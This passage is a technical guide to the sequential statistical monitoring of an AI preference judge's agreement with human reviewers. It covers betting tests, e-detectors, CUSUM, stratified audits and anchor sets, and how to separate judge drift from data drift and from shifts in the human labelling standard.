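
The *tolerated loss* is the largest fall in agreement that the company is willing to accept. Suppose it chooses 2 points for everyday chat. Agreement of 0.78 or higher then counts as healthy, and an alarm means strong evidence that agreement is below 0.78.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue for a margin like this because data often changes after deployment without doing much harm. In one experiment, they monitored a classifier trained on clean images of handwritten digits as it classified distorted ones, tolerating a 10% rise in its error rate. Moving the digit within the image was the only distortion that consistently pushed the error rate past the margin, although it looks like the mildest to a person. Shifts in preference pairs are probably no easier to assess by eye, so the alarm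 should depend on agreement and not on how different the new traffic looks.

A tolerated loss chosen after the results are in can justify any decision. If agreement has fallen to 0.77, a manager can set the tolerated loss above the observed fall to keep the judge, or below it to replace the judge.

No formula gives the right size of fall to tolerate, because no one can yet predict how much a given fall in agreement harms a policy. The audit budget sets a practical minimum. The company might like to tolerate a fall of only 1 point in health advice, but with 60 to 120 health audits a week it would wait many months for an alarm. If it isn't willing to tolerate a larger fall, it has to pay for more health audits. An alarm also takes longer the closer agreement is to the limit, so the limit should be somewhat above the level at which the company would stop using the judge's labels.

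### Why repeating an ordinary test fails

A 5% false-alarm rate is acceptable for one planned comparison. Suppose instead that the company tests every week whether chat agreement is below its launch level of 0.80, using only that week's audits. If the judge never changes, the 52 tests are independent, and the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

1 − 0.95^52 = 0.93

Testing against 0.78 lowers this chance to about 15% for a judge that stays at 0.80. But for a judge at exactly 0.78, a level the company has said it accepts, the chance is 93% again.

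Pooling all the audits so far and repeating the test after each new one still leads to false alarms. The tests are no longer independent, but each adds some chance of a false alarm, and a company that continues for long enough is certain to get one. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated this with random draws that each had a 60% chance of being 1. They calculated an ordinary lower bound on the average, designed to be wrong 10% of the time. Its error rate stayed within 10% when they checked it once, at a sample size fixed in advance, but quickly rose above 10% when they checked after every new draw. A rolling test did even worse in Li's experiments, raising false alarms on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

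The obvious fix is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5% among the tests, so each of 52 weekly tests is run at slightly less than 0.1%. Testing against 0.78, the company would still have a 78% chance of detecting a fall in agreement to 0.70 in the first week. After a fall to 0.75, the chance would be only 6% a week, so an alarm would take about four months on average.

The correction also requires the company to know how many tests it will run. If the audit has no end date, the company can give week i a share proportional to 1/i², but that leaves about 0.001% for the test in week 52. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that, at every sample size they tried, bounds corrected this way were looser than a bound from the betting method described below.

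### Control charts and cumulative sums

Factories have monitored their output with *control charts* for about a century. A chart plots each week's result around a centre line, with limits usually set three standard errors away. For 420 chat audits and a centre line of 0.80, the lower limit is 0.741. If nothing changes, a week's result will fall below that about once in 740 weeks. If agreement falls to 0.70, the chart has a 97% chance of showing it in the first week. After a fall to 0.77, the chance is only 8% a week, because each point uses only that week's audits.

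The limits also depend on the number of audits, not on how large a fall the company can tolerate. With four times as many audits, the lower limit would be 0.771, and the chart would flag smaller falls that the company may not care about.

The weekly check in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* resembles a control chart. Its acceptance band depends on how much the human raters disagree with one another on that week's sample. Raters disagree more on hard items, which widens the band, so the team doesn't mistake a harder sample for a decline in the judge. But careless raters would also widen the band and make a real decline harder to detect.

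*Cumulative-sum* tests, or CUSUM tests, combine evidence from many weeks. The company picks a healthy level, say 0.80, and a level it wants to detect, say 0.70. After each audit it multiplies a running score by how much likelier the result is at 0.70 than at 0.80. A disagreement multiplies the score by 0.30/0.20 = 1.5 and an agreement by 0.70/0.80 = 0.875. Whenever the score drops below 1, the company resets it to 1. (The name comes from adding logarithms, which is the same as multiplying.)

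Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, note that if both levels are known exactly, no other method with the same average time between false alarms has a shorter worst-case average delay. But the company doesn't know how far agreement will fall. With these multipliers, the score tends to shrink whenever true agreement is above about 0.752, so a lasting fall to 0.76 could go undetected for a long time. To set the alarm threshold precisely, the company also needs a good model or a long history of its healthy data.

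### Betting that agreement is too low

Zhou and colleagues searched for weak groups with a series of bets, known as a *betting test*. It doesn't require a model of the data, and it is *anytime-valid*, so the company can check it after every audit. The version here uses random audits to test the claim that chat agreement is at least 0.78.

The company starts with evidence of 1. Let x be 1 if the judge and the reviewer agree on the next pair, and 0 if they don't. Each audit multiplies the evidence by

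1 + λ(0.78 − x)

where λ is the *stake*, which here means the size of each bet. *Test Martingales for bounded random variables* (2021) gives an equivalent multiplier. With a stake of 0.3, each disagreement multiplies the evidence by 1.234 and each agreement by 0.934. After ten audits with seven agreements and three disagreements, it is 0.934^7 × 1.234^3 = 1.17. With eight agreements and two disagreements, it is 0.88.

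If true agreement is exactly 0.78, the average multiplier is 0.78 × 0.934 + 0.22 × 1.234 = 1. At higher agreement, the average is below 1. Since the evidence also can't go below zero, Ville's inequality applies, and an alarm at 20 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% over the whole life of the audit, as in Zhou and colleagues' test.

How quickly the evidence grows depends on its average logarithm. If true agreement is 0.70 from the start, each audit adds on average

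0.70 × ln(0.934) + 0.30 × ln(1.234) = 0.0153

Reaching the alarm threshold of ln(20) = 2.996 takes about 196 audits on average, or roughly half a week of chat audits. The standard deviation is almost 120 audits, so a single run could easily take 100 or 300. One planned test against the same limit would need about 180 audits for an 80% chance of detecting the fall.

The best stake depends on how far agreement has fallen.

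| Stake | Agreement 0.75 | Agreement 0.70 | Agreement 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,430 audits | 430 audits | 179 audits |
| 0.3 | 2,210 audits | 196 audits | 69 audits |
| 0.5 | Evidence tends to shrink | 174 audits | 48 audits |

With a small stake, the company detects small falls sooner and large falls later than it would with a large stake. It can change the stake between audits if it sets each stake before seeing the result. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses a formula that raises the stake when past results are far above the tolerated error rate and vary little. The stake must also be small enough that the evidence can't become negative. Here the maximum is 1/0.22, or about 4.5, and the paper allows at most half of that.

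The same bets can produce a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that with 95% probability all contain the true value. An ordinary 95% interval has this guarantee only for one sample size chosen in advance. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) runs a separate game against every possible value of the average and excludes those whose game has reached 20. The remaining values form the interval. The company would raise an alarm when the whole interval for agreement is below 0.78.

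A confidence sequence is useful because it shows managers a plausible range for agreement, not just whether there is an alarm. However, a typical sequence is about one and a half times as wide as an ordinary confidence interval, even at the sample size it is tuned for. For 420 audits with agreement near 0.80, that means about 6 percentage points either side instead of 4.

### When the judge has been healthy for months

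The figure of 196 audits holds only if agreement has already fallen when the test starts. While the judge is healthy, the evidence shrinks, because the company keeps betting that agreement is too low and losing. At a true agreement of 0.80, each audit lowers the logarithm of the evidence by about 0.0126. After ten healthy weeks and 4,200 chat audits, the evidence has shrunk by a factor of e^53. If agreement then falls to 0.70, the test first has to make up that loss, so the alarm would take about 3,650 audits, or almost nine weeks. In Timans and colleagues' analysis, too, the worst-case delay is longer the later a change occurs.

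The company can avoid this by starting a new test at regular intervals, but every new test adds another chance of a false alarm. One solution is to give the tests starting values below 1 that add up to no more than 1, which Shin and colleagues point out keeps the lifetime bound. The company could start a test every week, with starting values proportional to 1/i² for week i, and raise the alarm when the total evidence reaches 20. Later tests start with lower values, so the delay still grows, but only slowly.

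The other solution is an *e-detector*, Shin and colleagues' general method for detecting a change at an unknown time. Two versions use the same multipliers as the betting test. The CUSUM version resets the evidence to 1 before the next audit whenever it is below 1. The Shiryaev–Roberts version adds 1 to the evidence before each multiplication, which is equivalent to starting a new test at every audit and summing the evidence from all the tests. At the same threshold, it never raises the alarm later than the CUSUM version.

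Unlike a single betting test, an e-detector guarantees that the average number of audits before a false alarm is at least the threshold, as long as the judge stays healthy. With a threshold of 20, false alarms could come every 20 audits on average, and the company could complete 20 audits in a morning. Shin and colleagues used a threshold of 1,000 games when tracking a basketball team's scores, so that false alarms would be more than ten regular seasons apart on average. For an average of at least two years, the example company would need a threshold of 420 audits a week × 104 weeks = 43,680.

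The table shows how many audits each method would need after agreement falls from 0.80 to 0.70, assuming a stake of 0.3 and average growth rates.

| Method | Fall at the start | Fall after ten weeks | Fall after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One betting test, alarm at 20 | 196 | 3,650 | 18,160 |
| A new test every week, alarm at a total of 20 | 229 | 542 | 748 |
| CUSUM e-detector, alarm at 43,680 | 699 | 699 | 699 |

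After a healthy year, a single test would take another 43 weeks to raise the alarm, while either of the others would take less than two. The e-detector's delay doesn't depend on how long the judge was healthy, but its guarantee against false alarms is weaker. An average of two years between false alarms is compatible with about a 39% chance of one in the first year. The real rate would usually be lower, since Shin and colleagues describe this threshold as possibly very conservative for the CUSUM version.

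*Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) notes that limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm often delays detection more than limiting how frequently false alarms occur. The longer delay is probably worth accepting if a false alarm would halt an expensive training run. An e-detector, which limits their frequency, is the better choice if a false alarm would only lead to a few hundred extra audits.

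Another option is to use only a recent window of audits. Timans and colleagues found that this makes a monitor react faster but can raise the risk of false alarms. The company can safely use a window to choose its next stake, because that choice still depends only on past results, but deleting old losses from the evidence itself breaks the lifetime bound.

### Unequal sampling rates and several strata

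Every pair within everyday chat has the same chance of selection, but to test overall agreement, the company has to weight its audits. If it draws 200 pairs from each of the three strata, a disagreement should count as 2.1 in chat, 0.6 in coding and 0.3 in health. Each weight is the stratum's share of traffic divided by its share of audits.

Suppose the company tolerates a fall of 2 percentage points from the overall baseline agreement of 0.782, so disagreement may be at most 0.238. With a stake of 0.3, each chat disagreement multiplies the evidence by 1.559, each health disagreement by 1.019, and any agreement by 0.929.

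The order of the audits now matters. If reviewers finish all the chat pairs first, the average weighted disagreement will be 2.1 × 0.20 = 0.42, even though the judge is as good as at launch. The evidence would then reach 20 after about 100 audits and raise a false alarm. The company can prevent this by combining one audit from each stratum into a single score, 0.7 × chat + 0.2 × coding + 0.1 × health, where each term is 1 for a disagreement and 0 for an agreement. The score is always between 0 and 1, and its average is the overall disagreement rate. A strict reviewer whose labels all arrive together can cause a similar false alarm, so the company should also mix labels from different reviewers.

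When each pair has its own sampling probability and the estimate includes a model's predictions, a single audit can count so heavily that the evidence falls below zero. Li prevents this by limiting the stake according to the sampling probability.

A test of overall agreement can miss a fall confined to one stratum. Li monitored an AI product using a strong judge's scores as the reference. A pooled test never detected a mild decline in one topic, even when the strong judge scored 30% of the items, but separate tests for each topic detected it at the same sampling rates. The reference was an AI judge rather than human audits, but pooling dilutes a decline in one topic the same way with either.

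If the company runs three separate tests and wants a 5% bound across all three, the Bonferroni correction raises each threshold from 20 to 60. Because evidence grows by multiplication, this requires only 37% more audits. Alternatively, the company can average the evidence from the three tests and raise the alarm when the average reaches 20. This keeps the 5% bound and is never slower than the Bonferroni correction, because the average is at least 20 whenever one test reaches 60. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) studies this kind of problem, testing the hypothesis that all the monitored streams are healthy.

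It is harder to draw a conclusion about overall agreement from separate tests, because many combinations of stratum results give the same average. Election auditors face the same problem when they check ballots from different voting systems. In *Risk-Limiting Audits by Stratified Union-Intersection Tests of Elections (SUITE)* (2018), Ottoboni, Stark and colleagues consider every way that errors large enough to change the outcome could be divided among the strata, and stop the audit only if the evidence rules out every such division. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) describes a later method by Spertus, Sridhar and Stark that multiplies the evidence from the strata for each combination. When only the weighted average matters, this can be much more efficient than a Bonferroni correction.

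### Allowing for an uncertain launch baseline

The betting test treats 0.78 as a fixed limit, but the launch figure of 0.80 is itself an estimate. If true agreement at launch was only 0.77, the test will eventually raise an alarm although nothing has changed. *Supervised risk monitoring*, Podkopaev and Ramdas's method, allows for this by putting a margin of error around both figures. It raises an alarm when

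L_t > U_0 + ε

For an audit, U_0 is an upper bound on the disagreement rate at launch, L_t is a lower bound on the average disagreement rate since then, and ε is the tolerated loss. L_t comes from a confidence sequence, so the company can check it at any time. The chance of a false alarm is at most the sum of the two bounds' error rates, for example 2.5% + 2.5% = 5%.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple formula for the launch bound, U_0, which is the disagreement measured on n launch pairs plus √(ln(1/0.025) / 2n). With 5,000 chat pairs and disagreement of 0.20, U_0 is 0.219, and adding the tolerated loss of 0.02 gives an alarm threshold of 0.239. With only 500 launch pairs, the threshold is 0.281, so the company could raise an alarm only after showing that agreement was below about 0.72. Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend tighter bounds that adapt to the variance of the data. In one simulation,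 1,000 launch examples gave a margin of about 2.5 points.

A company without a usable launch test could look for any change in agreement, whatever its starting level. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes a way to do this with confidence sequences that run backwards in time. This method would not show whether agreement was acceptable before or after the change.

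The method allows the data to keep changing after launch, but it tests the running average, which reacts late to a sudden fall in agreement. If disagreement is 0.20 for ten weeks and then jumps to 0.30, the running average takes two and a half weeks to pass 0.22, even with perfect measurements. If the jump comes after a year at 0.20, it takes 13 weeks. The margins of error add to the delay.

Timans and colleagues instead test whether the current error rate has exceeded the limit at any time. They compared several monitors on an image classifier as unfamiliar images became more common. The plain running average, without a margin of error, followed the true error rate closely but raised too many false alarms. The betting test reacted fastest among the methods that controlled false alarms. It still needs restarts, because a long period of acceptable error rates also delays its alarm.

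### Adding cheap AI labels

A second AI model can label many more pairs than people can. As the sole reference, it would miss the errors it shares with the judge. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use AI labels to make the estimate more precise and human labels to correct it. Applied to an audit, their estimate of the judge's disagreement rate at each step is

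R = ηA + H − ηB

Here A is how often the second model disagrees with the judge on unaudited pairs, and B is how often it does so on audited pairs. H is how often people disagree with the judge on those same audited pairs. The number η sets how much the estimate relies on the AI labels. The monitor averages R over all steps so far, then applies the same alarm rule as supervised risk monitoring.

Suppose the second model disagrees with the judge on 12% of unaudited pairs and 13% of audited ones, while people disagree with the judge on 28% of the audited pairs. With η = 1, the estimated rate of human disagreement with the judge is 0.12 + 0.28 − 0.13 = 0.27. Without the human labels, the company would have estimated 12%. The labels correct for the disagreements that the second model misses, provided that the audited and unaudited pairs are random samples of the same traffic.

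A bad second model doesn't bias the estimate, but it adds noise if the estimate relies on it too much. The best η is

η = Cov(h, b) / [(1 + n/N) Var(b)]

where h and b are 1 if the person and the second model, respectively, disagree with the judge on a pair, and n and N are the numbers of audited and unaudited pairs. If the second model's disagreements have nothing to do with people's, the covariance is zero and the formula ignores the AI labels. Zhang and colleagues estimate η from the last 60 steps, which preserves the false-alarm guarantee because it uses only past data.

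They tested the method on a small Qwen model that answered questions from several public benchmarks. At each step, the monitor received one labelled item and 15 unlabelled ones. From step 200 on, they replaced the questions with harder ones that the model couldn't answer correctly. The running average error passed the tolerated limit at step 280. The monitor with AI labels raised the alarm at about step 500, and the supervised monitor at about step 530.

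Using roughly 7,500 AI labels thus saved about 30 labelled items. Alarms came earlier with a better labelling model, at step 450 on average with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and step 509 with a small Qwen model. All of these alarms came long after the change, partly because the method tracks a running average. The researchers also allowed a total false-alarm probability of 25%, so a monitor with a 5% limit would have been slower. The labelled items came from benchmarks with known answers, which are less noisy than human preferences.

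The gain for a preference pipeline depends on how often the second model catches the judge's errors. At the accuracy and error correlation that Hossain and colleagues measured for frontier judges on RewardBench, the correlation between h and b would be about 0.4. Even unlimited AI labels would then improve the estimate's precision only as much as about 20% more human audits would. For the example company, that is about 120 audits a week, or $80, so the AI labels are worthwhile only if they cost less than that.

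Monitors that use no human labels rely on assumptions about the accuracy of the AI labels that are hard to check. Zhang and colleagues included one such monitor in a test on increasingly noisy images. The error rate passed the limit at step 600. The monitor that used both human and AI labels raised the alarm at about step 760, and supervised monitoring did so at about step 800. The monitor without human labels never raised an alarm.

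## Finding out whether the judge, the data or the human standard changed

Suppose the example company's overall agreement falls from 0.782 to 0.762, and enough audits confirm that the fall is real. At least two explanations fit that figure exactly.

| | Everyday chat | Coding | Health advice | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 70% of pairs, 0.80 | 20% of pairs, 0.76 | 10% of pairs, 0.70 | 0.782 |
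| More health prompts, same judge | 50% of pairs, 0.80 | 20% of pairs, 0.76 | 30% of pairs, 0.70 | 0.762 |
| Same prompts, two points lost in every stratum | 70% of pairs, 0.78 | 20% of pairs, 0.74 | 10% of pairs, 0.68 | 0.762 |

If agreement fell only because health prompts tripled, the judge is as good as before at each kind of prompt, and restoring an older version won't help. If agreement fell by two points in every stratum, the judge, the pairs or the reviewers have changed. The overall figure can also hide a decline within strata. If everyday chat grew to 90% of traffic, with coding and health at 5% each, every stratum could lose a point and overall agreement would still be 0.783.

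### Separating the mix of prompts from agreement within strata

Let W be a stratum's share of traffic and a the agreement in it, with 0 for launch and 1 for the current period. The change in overall agreement A is then

A₁ − A₀ = Σ (W₁ − W₀) a₀ + Σ W₁ (a₁ − a₀)

where both sums run over the strata. The left-hand sum is the *mix effect*, the change that would have happened if agreement in each stratum had stayed at its launch level. The right-hand sum is the *within-stratum effect*. In the table, the extra health prompts give a mix effect of −2 points and a within-stratum effect of zero, and the uniform loss gives the reverse. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) uses the same split for prediction models in general, and calls the two parts covariate shift and outcome shift.

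The mix effect needs no new human labels, because it depends only on traffic counts and the launch results. With a launch test of 5,000 random pairs, its standard error here is about 0.4 points. The within-stratum effect depends on current audits, and one week at the rate of 600 audits a week gives a standard error of about 1.7 points. The company can calculate the mix effect the same day, but it may need months of audits to confirm a two-point loss within the strata.

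When both the prompt mix and the agreement within a category change, the share of the loss attributed to each depends on the choice of weights. Suppose health prompts triple and agreement on them falls from 0.70 to 0.65, leaving overall agreement at 0.747. The formula weights the fall in health agreement by the current share of health prompts, 30%, and so attributes 1.5 points of the loss to that fall and 2.0 to the mix. Using the launch share of 10% would attribute 0.5 points to the fall and 3.0 to the mix. Current shares are more useful for deciding what to do next, but the company should choose one set of weights and keep using it.

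The formula fails for prompts that barely existed at launch. If the company starts offering legal help, and this grows to 5% of traffic with agreement of 0.60, overall agreement falls to 0.773 even if nothing else changes. The company has no launch figure for legal help, so it can't tell whether agreement on it has fallen. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) compares performance on the kinds of case that both periods share, and counts the loss from rare or unseen cases separately. The company can similarly report agreement on legal help separately.

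### Why a fall within a stratum does not prove judge drift

Suppose that at launch, 60% of the questions in the health stratum are about general wellness and 40% are about medicines. The judge agrees with reviewers on 80% of the wellness questions and 55% of the medicine questions, which gives the launch figure of 0.70. If medicine questions grow to 60% of the stratum, agreement falls to 0.65 with the same judge and the same reviewers. Finer strata would expose this shift, but there is always some feature the company hasn't stratified by.

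A change in the policy can have a similar effect even if the prompts stay the same. If training removes the policy's worst answers, the two responses in a pair become more alike, which makes the choice harder for both the judge and the reviewers. A new guideline can also lower agreement, as with the rule that an answer must state any drug interaction in its first sentence.

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* looks for subgroups in which performance has fallen sharply, and requires an expert to decide beforehand the smallest group and the smallest fall worth reporting. This can show the company where agreement fell, but not whether the judge or the reviewers changed. To find that out, the company has to hold some parts of the comparison fixed.

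### Changing one thing at a time

An *anchor set* is a fixed, held-out set of response pairs with stored human labels. The current judge relabels these pairs at intervals. For each pair, the company should store both responses and their order, the individual human labels, the version of the guidelines and the launch judge's label. If it also keeps a working copy of the launch judge, it can make three comparisons.

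| Comparison | What stays fixed | What a worse result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The current judge labels the anchors again | Pairs and human labels | Judge drift |
| The earlier judge labels the fresh audit sample | Judge | Data drift or a change in the human standard |
| People label old anchors again, blind | Pairs | A change in the human standard, or careless reviewers |

"Blind" means that reviewers see the old anchors mixed with fresh pairs, without the stored labels. The company should correct the earlier judge's result on fresh pairs for any change in the mix of prompts before comparing it with the launch baseline. It can then interpret the results together.

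| Current judge on anchors | Earlier judge on fresh pairs | People's new labels on anchors | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | As at launch | As before | Judge drift |
| As at launch | Worse | As before | Data drift |
| As at launch | Worse | Different | Change in the human standard, perhaps with data drift |
| Worse | Worse | As before | Judge drift and data drift |
| Worse | Worse | Different | Judge drift and a change in the human standard, perhaps with data drift |
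| Worse | As at launch | Different | Judge drift, and a new standard that hasn't lowered the earlier judge's agreement on current traffic |
| As at launch | As at launch | Different | A new standard that doesn't explain the fall; check for judge drift on pairs unlike the anchors |
| As at launch | As at launch | As before | Chance, or judge drift on pairs unlike the anchors |

To check for drift that the anchors missed, the company can compare the earlier and current judges on the same fresh pairs. If the earlier judge agrees with reviewers more often, the current judge has drifted on something the anchors don't cover.

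When several things have changed, the company can estimate the size of each change by varying one factor per step. Suppose the anchors are a random sample of launch traffic and overall agreement has fallen to 0.722.

| Judge | Pairs | Human labels | Agreement | Change from the line above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | Anchors | Launch | 0.782 | |
| Current | Anchors | Launch | 0.772 | −1 point, from the judge |
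| Current | Anchors | Current | 0.742 | −3 points, from the human standard |
| Current | Fresh | Current | 0.722 | −2 points, from the data |

Here most of the loss comes from the human standard, so giving the judge the new guidelines matters more than replacing its model. The order of the steps affects the split, as it did with the mix of prompts, and each figure has sampling error. With a few hundred anchors, the company can trust the large steps but not a loss of one point.

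Some maintenance schemes update the judge without diagnosing why its error rose. *PromptOps* describes software that can rewrite the judge's prompt whenever its recent error against human feedback passes a threshold. A new prompt may help if users have started asking different questions, but if the reviewers have become careless, the software will fit the judge to their mistakes. The experiments couldn't show this problem because they used a dataset's reference labels as ideal feedback. Rewriting also makes later diagnosis harder, because each rewrite that changes the prompt produces a new judge that needs its own anchor results. On a fixed schedule, the software made as many as six rewrites over 500 conversation turns.

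### Labels that change when nothing else has

A judge may label the same pair differently from one run to the next by chance. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, asked GPT-4o 100 times which of two business models was more likely to succeed. The probability it gave to one of them ranged from 0.68 to 0.92, and the range was as wide at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness. If a judge has a 0.8 probability of picking a particular response each time, two runs will disagree on that pair 32% of the time. The company should have the launch judge label all the anchors at least twice, and treat later changes as drift only if they exceed the differences between those runs.

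People are even less consistent. In the summarization data used for *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, two annotators agreed on roughly 75% of pairs, so if one person labelled each anchor at launch and another labels it now, about a quarter of the labels will differ even under the same standard. The company therefore has to compare the agreement between new and stored labels with 75%, not 100%. If the new labels match the stored ones on 65% of 200 anchors, the standard error is about 3.4 points, and the ten-point shortfall is unlikely to be chance.

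To tell a new standard from careless reviewing, the company can check how often current reviewers agree with one another. If they have all adopted a new rule, they should agree about as often as before, and the changed labels should follow a pattern, such as favouring answers that mention drug interactions early. Careless reviewers will agree less often, and their changes will follow no clear pattern.

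The company can also test whether the model behind the judge has changed without human labels. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) points out that a provider may change its software, its hardware or the model itself under a version name that is supposed to be fixed. The study tracks the probabilities that a model assigns to its output tokens, and reports detecting changes as small as a single step of further training. Many providers don't reveal these probabilities, but the method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) needs only the output. It searches for inputs on which a tiny change to the model greatly alters the output, then monitors those inputs, at about a thirtieth of the cost of the next best output-only method.

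Such a detector is useful for deciding when to relabel the anchors, but it is far more sensitive than a company needs. A change too small to reverse any preference label could still set it off. It also monitors only the model, so it can't detect an edit to the judge's rubric.

### Comparing two judges on current traffic

If the company can still run the earlier judge, it can measure judge drift on today's traffic with few human labels. When the earlier and current judges choose the same response, they either both agree with the reviewer or both disagree. Any difference between their rates of agreement with the reviewer therefore comes from pairs on which they choose differently, so reviewers need to label only those pairs.

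Suppose the company runs the earlier judge on 10,000 random pairs from the current week and finds that it differs from the current judge on 1,000 of them, or 10%. Reviewers then label a random 200 of those 1,000 and side with the earlier judge on 120. The new judge's agreement is lower by

0.10 × (120/200 − 80/200) = 0.02

or 2 points, with a standard error of about 0.7. By comparing one period's audits with another's, the company would need about 6,500 audits in each period for a similar chance of detecting a loss of that size. At the price of about $12 per 1,000 judgments reported for GPT-6 Astra, running the earlier judge costs $120, and the 200 human comparisons cost about $134.

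Both judges label the same pairs and the same reviewers check them, so neither data drift nor a change in the human standard can produce the difference between the judges. The result doesn't measure how much those other changes contributed to the fall. The comparison also requires the old judge. A company can store the weights of an open-weight model, but a provider can withdraw a hosted model at any time, as happened during Sunkavalli's study. The company should run this comparison before a planned replacement, while it still has access to both versions.

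### Li's test of an anchor set

When a strong AI judge scores a sample of an AI product's responses and the scores fall, either the responses have become worse or the judge has become harsher. Li built an anchor set to determine which.

Li had a cheap judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, score every response and a strong one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, score a random 30%. The data were 1,498 AI responses from HelpSteer2, which people had rated on five qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity, and 1,498 summaries of Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, which people had rated on four qualities. Li used each dataset to simulate streams of 1,200 items in which something changed after item 300, with 60 streams for each condition.

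Li set aside 200 items with their human scores as anchors. At every fifth position in the stream, the current strong judge scored one anchor, drawn at random. With scores from 0 to 1, the quantity of interest was

g = (judge's score − human score + 1) / 2

which equals 0.5 when the two scores match and rises as the judge becomes more lenient. The baseline was the launch judge's average g over the whole anchor set.

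Two sets of betting tests, which accumulate evidence after every observation, ran side by side. The anchor tests checked for a shift in g in either direction. The main tests checked, separately for each topic and quality, whether the strong judge's scores on the product's own responses had fallen by more than 0.05. Each set had at most a 10% chance of ever raising a false alarm. A worse product can't affect the anchor tests, because the anchors and their human scores never change.

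A harsher judge, however, lowers the product's scores as well as the anchor scores, and if the main alarm comes first, the team will blame the product. Li's remedy is a *guard window*, in which the team waits for a set number of further items after a main alarm. If the anchor alarm has sounded by the end of the window, the team concludes that the judge changed. Otherwise, it concludes that the product did.

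Li tried two real changes to the judge. One replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was generally more lenient. The other kept the model but changed its instructions to reserve the top score for flawless work and to give the lower score when two scores seemed equally suitable.

| Change to the judge | Anchors | Guard window | Correct verdicts, HelpSteer2 | Correct verdicts, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
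| New model | 50, one at every 20th position | 50 items | 4 of 60 (7%) | 4 of 60 (7%) |
| New model | 150, one at every 8th position | 50 items | 37 of 60 | 23 of 60 |
| New model | 200, one at every 5th position | 50 items | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Stricter prompt | 200, one at every 5th position | 50 items | 91 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| Stricter prompt | 200, one at every 5th position | 300 items | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |

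The gain from 7% to 100% probably came largely from having the judge score anchors more often. It scored 180 anchors after the change when they appeared at every fifth position, compared with 45 at every twentieth. Even with the more frequent anchors, the median delay for the new model was about 500 items on HelpSteer2, or about 100 scored anchors. Li never saw the new model's leniency blamed on the product, but this was partly guaranteed because the main tests check only for falling scores, and a lenient judge raises them.

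The stricter prompt is a harder test because it can trigger the main alarm. A longer guard window reduced wrong verdicts on HelpSteer2 from 29 to 10. On TL;DR, the prompt lowered scores further, so the anchor alarm came sooner and the wrong verdicts disappeared.

The 110 correct verdicts out of 120 on HelpSteer2 include runs where the product had also become worse. Li's rule gave the verdict "the judge changed" in 57 of the 60 runs where only the judge had changed and in 53 of the 60 where both had, and it counts that verdict as correct in both groups. A team following the rule in those 53 runs would not have been alerted to a real decline in its product. Li accepts this on the grounds that the main alarm can't be trusted until the team has dealt with the judge.

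With too few anchors, the rule can attribute a change in the judge to the product, which can be worse than missing the change. When Li artificially lowered the judge's scores by 0.25 and used 50 anchors at every twentieth position, the rule attributed the drop to the product in 48 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 58 of 60 on TL;DR. With 200 anchors at every fifth position, it made this error in none of the HelpSteer2 runs and five of the TL;DR runs.

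On streams without any change, the anchor method wrongly reported a changed judge in 2 of 60 streams on each dataset. The rolling z-test's false-alarm rate was 75% on HelpSteer2 and 67% on TL;DR. In 16 of the 60 HelpSteer2 runs with a real change, the z-test raised its alarm before the change happened. A Page–Hinkley test, a classical method similar to CUSUM, had a false-alarm rate of 8% after Li calibrated it on 60 extra streams, but it detected the new model in only 8% of the HelpSteer2 runs.

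The main tests also had to be separate for each topic, because a pooled test completely missed a mild decline in one topic. Separate tests detected it in about half the runs when the strong judge scored 20% of responses, and in almost three quarters when it scored 30%. But the anchor tests pool all topics, so a change in the judge that affected only coding would be hard to detect. Dividing 200 anchors among the example company's three strata would leave about 67 in each.

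### Carrying Li's method over to preference pairs

Li measured shifts in scores. A uniform shift doesn't change which response wins, so the leniency Li detected in every HelpSteer2 run might not have altered any preference labels. For a preference judge, the company should instead record whether each new label matches the stored human label and whether it matches the launch judge's label. It needs both because corrections and new errors can cancel out in the rate of agreement with the human labels.

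Li's main tests also treat an AI judge as the reference, with no fresh human labels, so a decline that the strong judge can't recognise would set off neither alarm. The example company relies mainly on people's labels on fresh pairs, where judge drift causes a real fall in agreement rather than a misleading one. The company can still use a guard window to decide how long to wait for the anchors before looking for another cause. But it can't then adopt Li's conclusion, because even if the judge is unchanged, both data drift and a change in the human standard remain possible.

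Most companies can use a simpler procedure than Li's. Labelling 200 anchors with GPT-6 Astra costs about $2.40, so a company can relabel the whole set every week and after every known change, instead of drawing one anchor at a time. If the judge is nearly deterministic, one pass each time is enough, because repeating it immediately adds almost nothing. It remains uncertain whether 200 anchors represent 100,000 pairs.

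### Are 30 to 50 anchors enough?

Camuffo and colleagues give the most specific published rules for a fixed set of this kind. The rules are for researchers who use language models to label business documents, such as company reports and investor pitches. The researcher fixes an audit set at the start, stores a digital fingerprint of the file so that nobody can alter it unnoticed, and reruns the set whenever the provider, model version, settings or hardware changes. A change in Cohen's kappa of less than 0.05 in either direction passes, 0.05 to 0.10 is a warning, and 0.10 or more means that the researcher should stop and find the cause or return to the old version.

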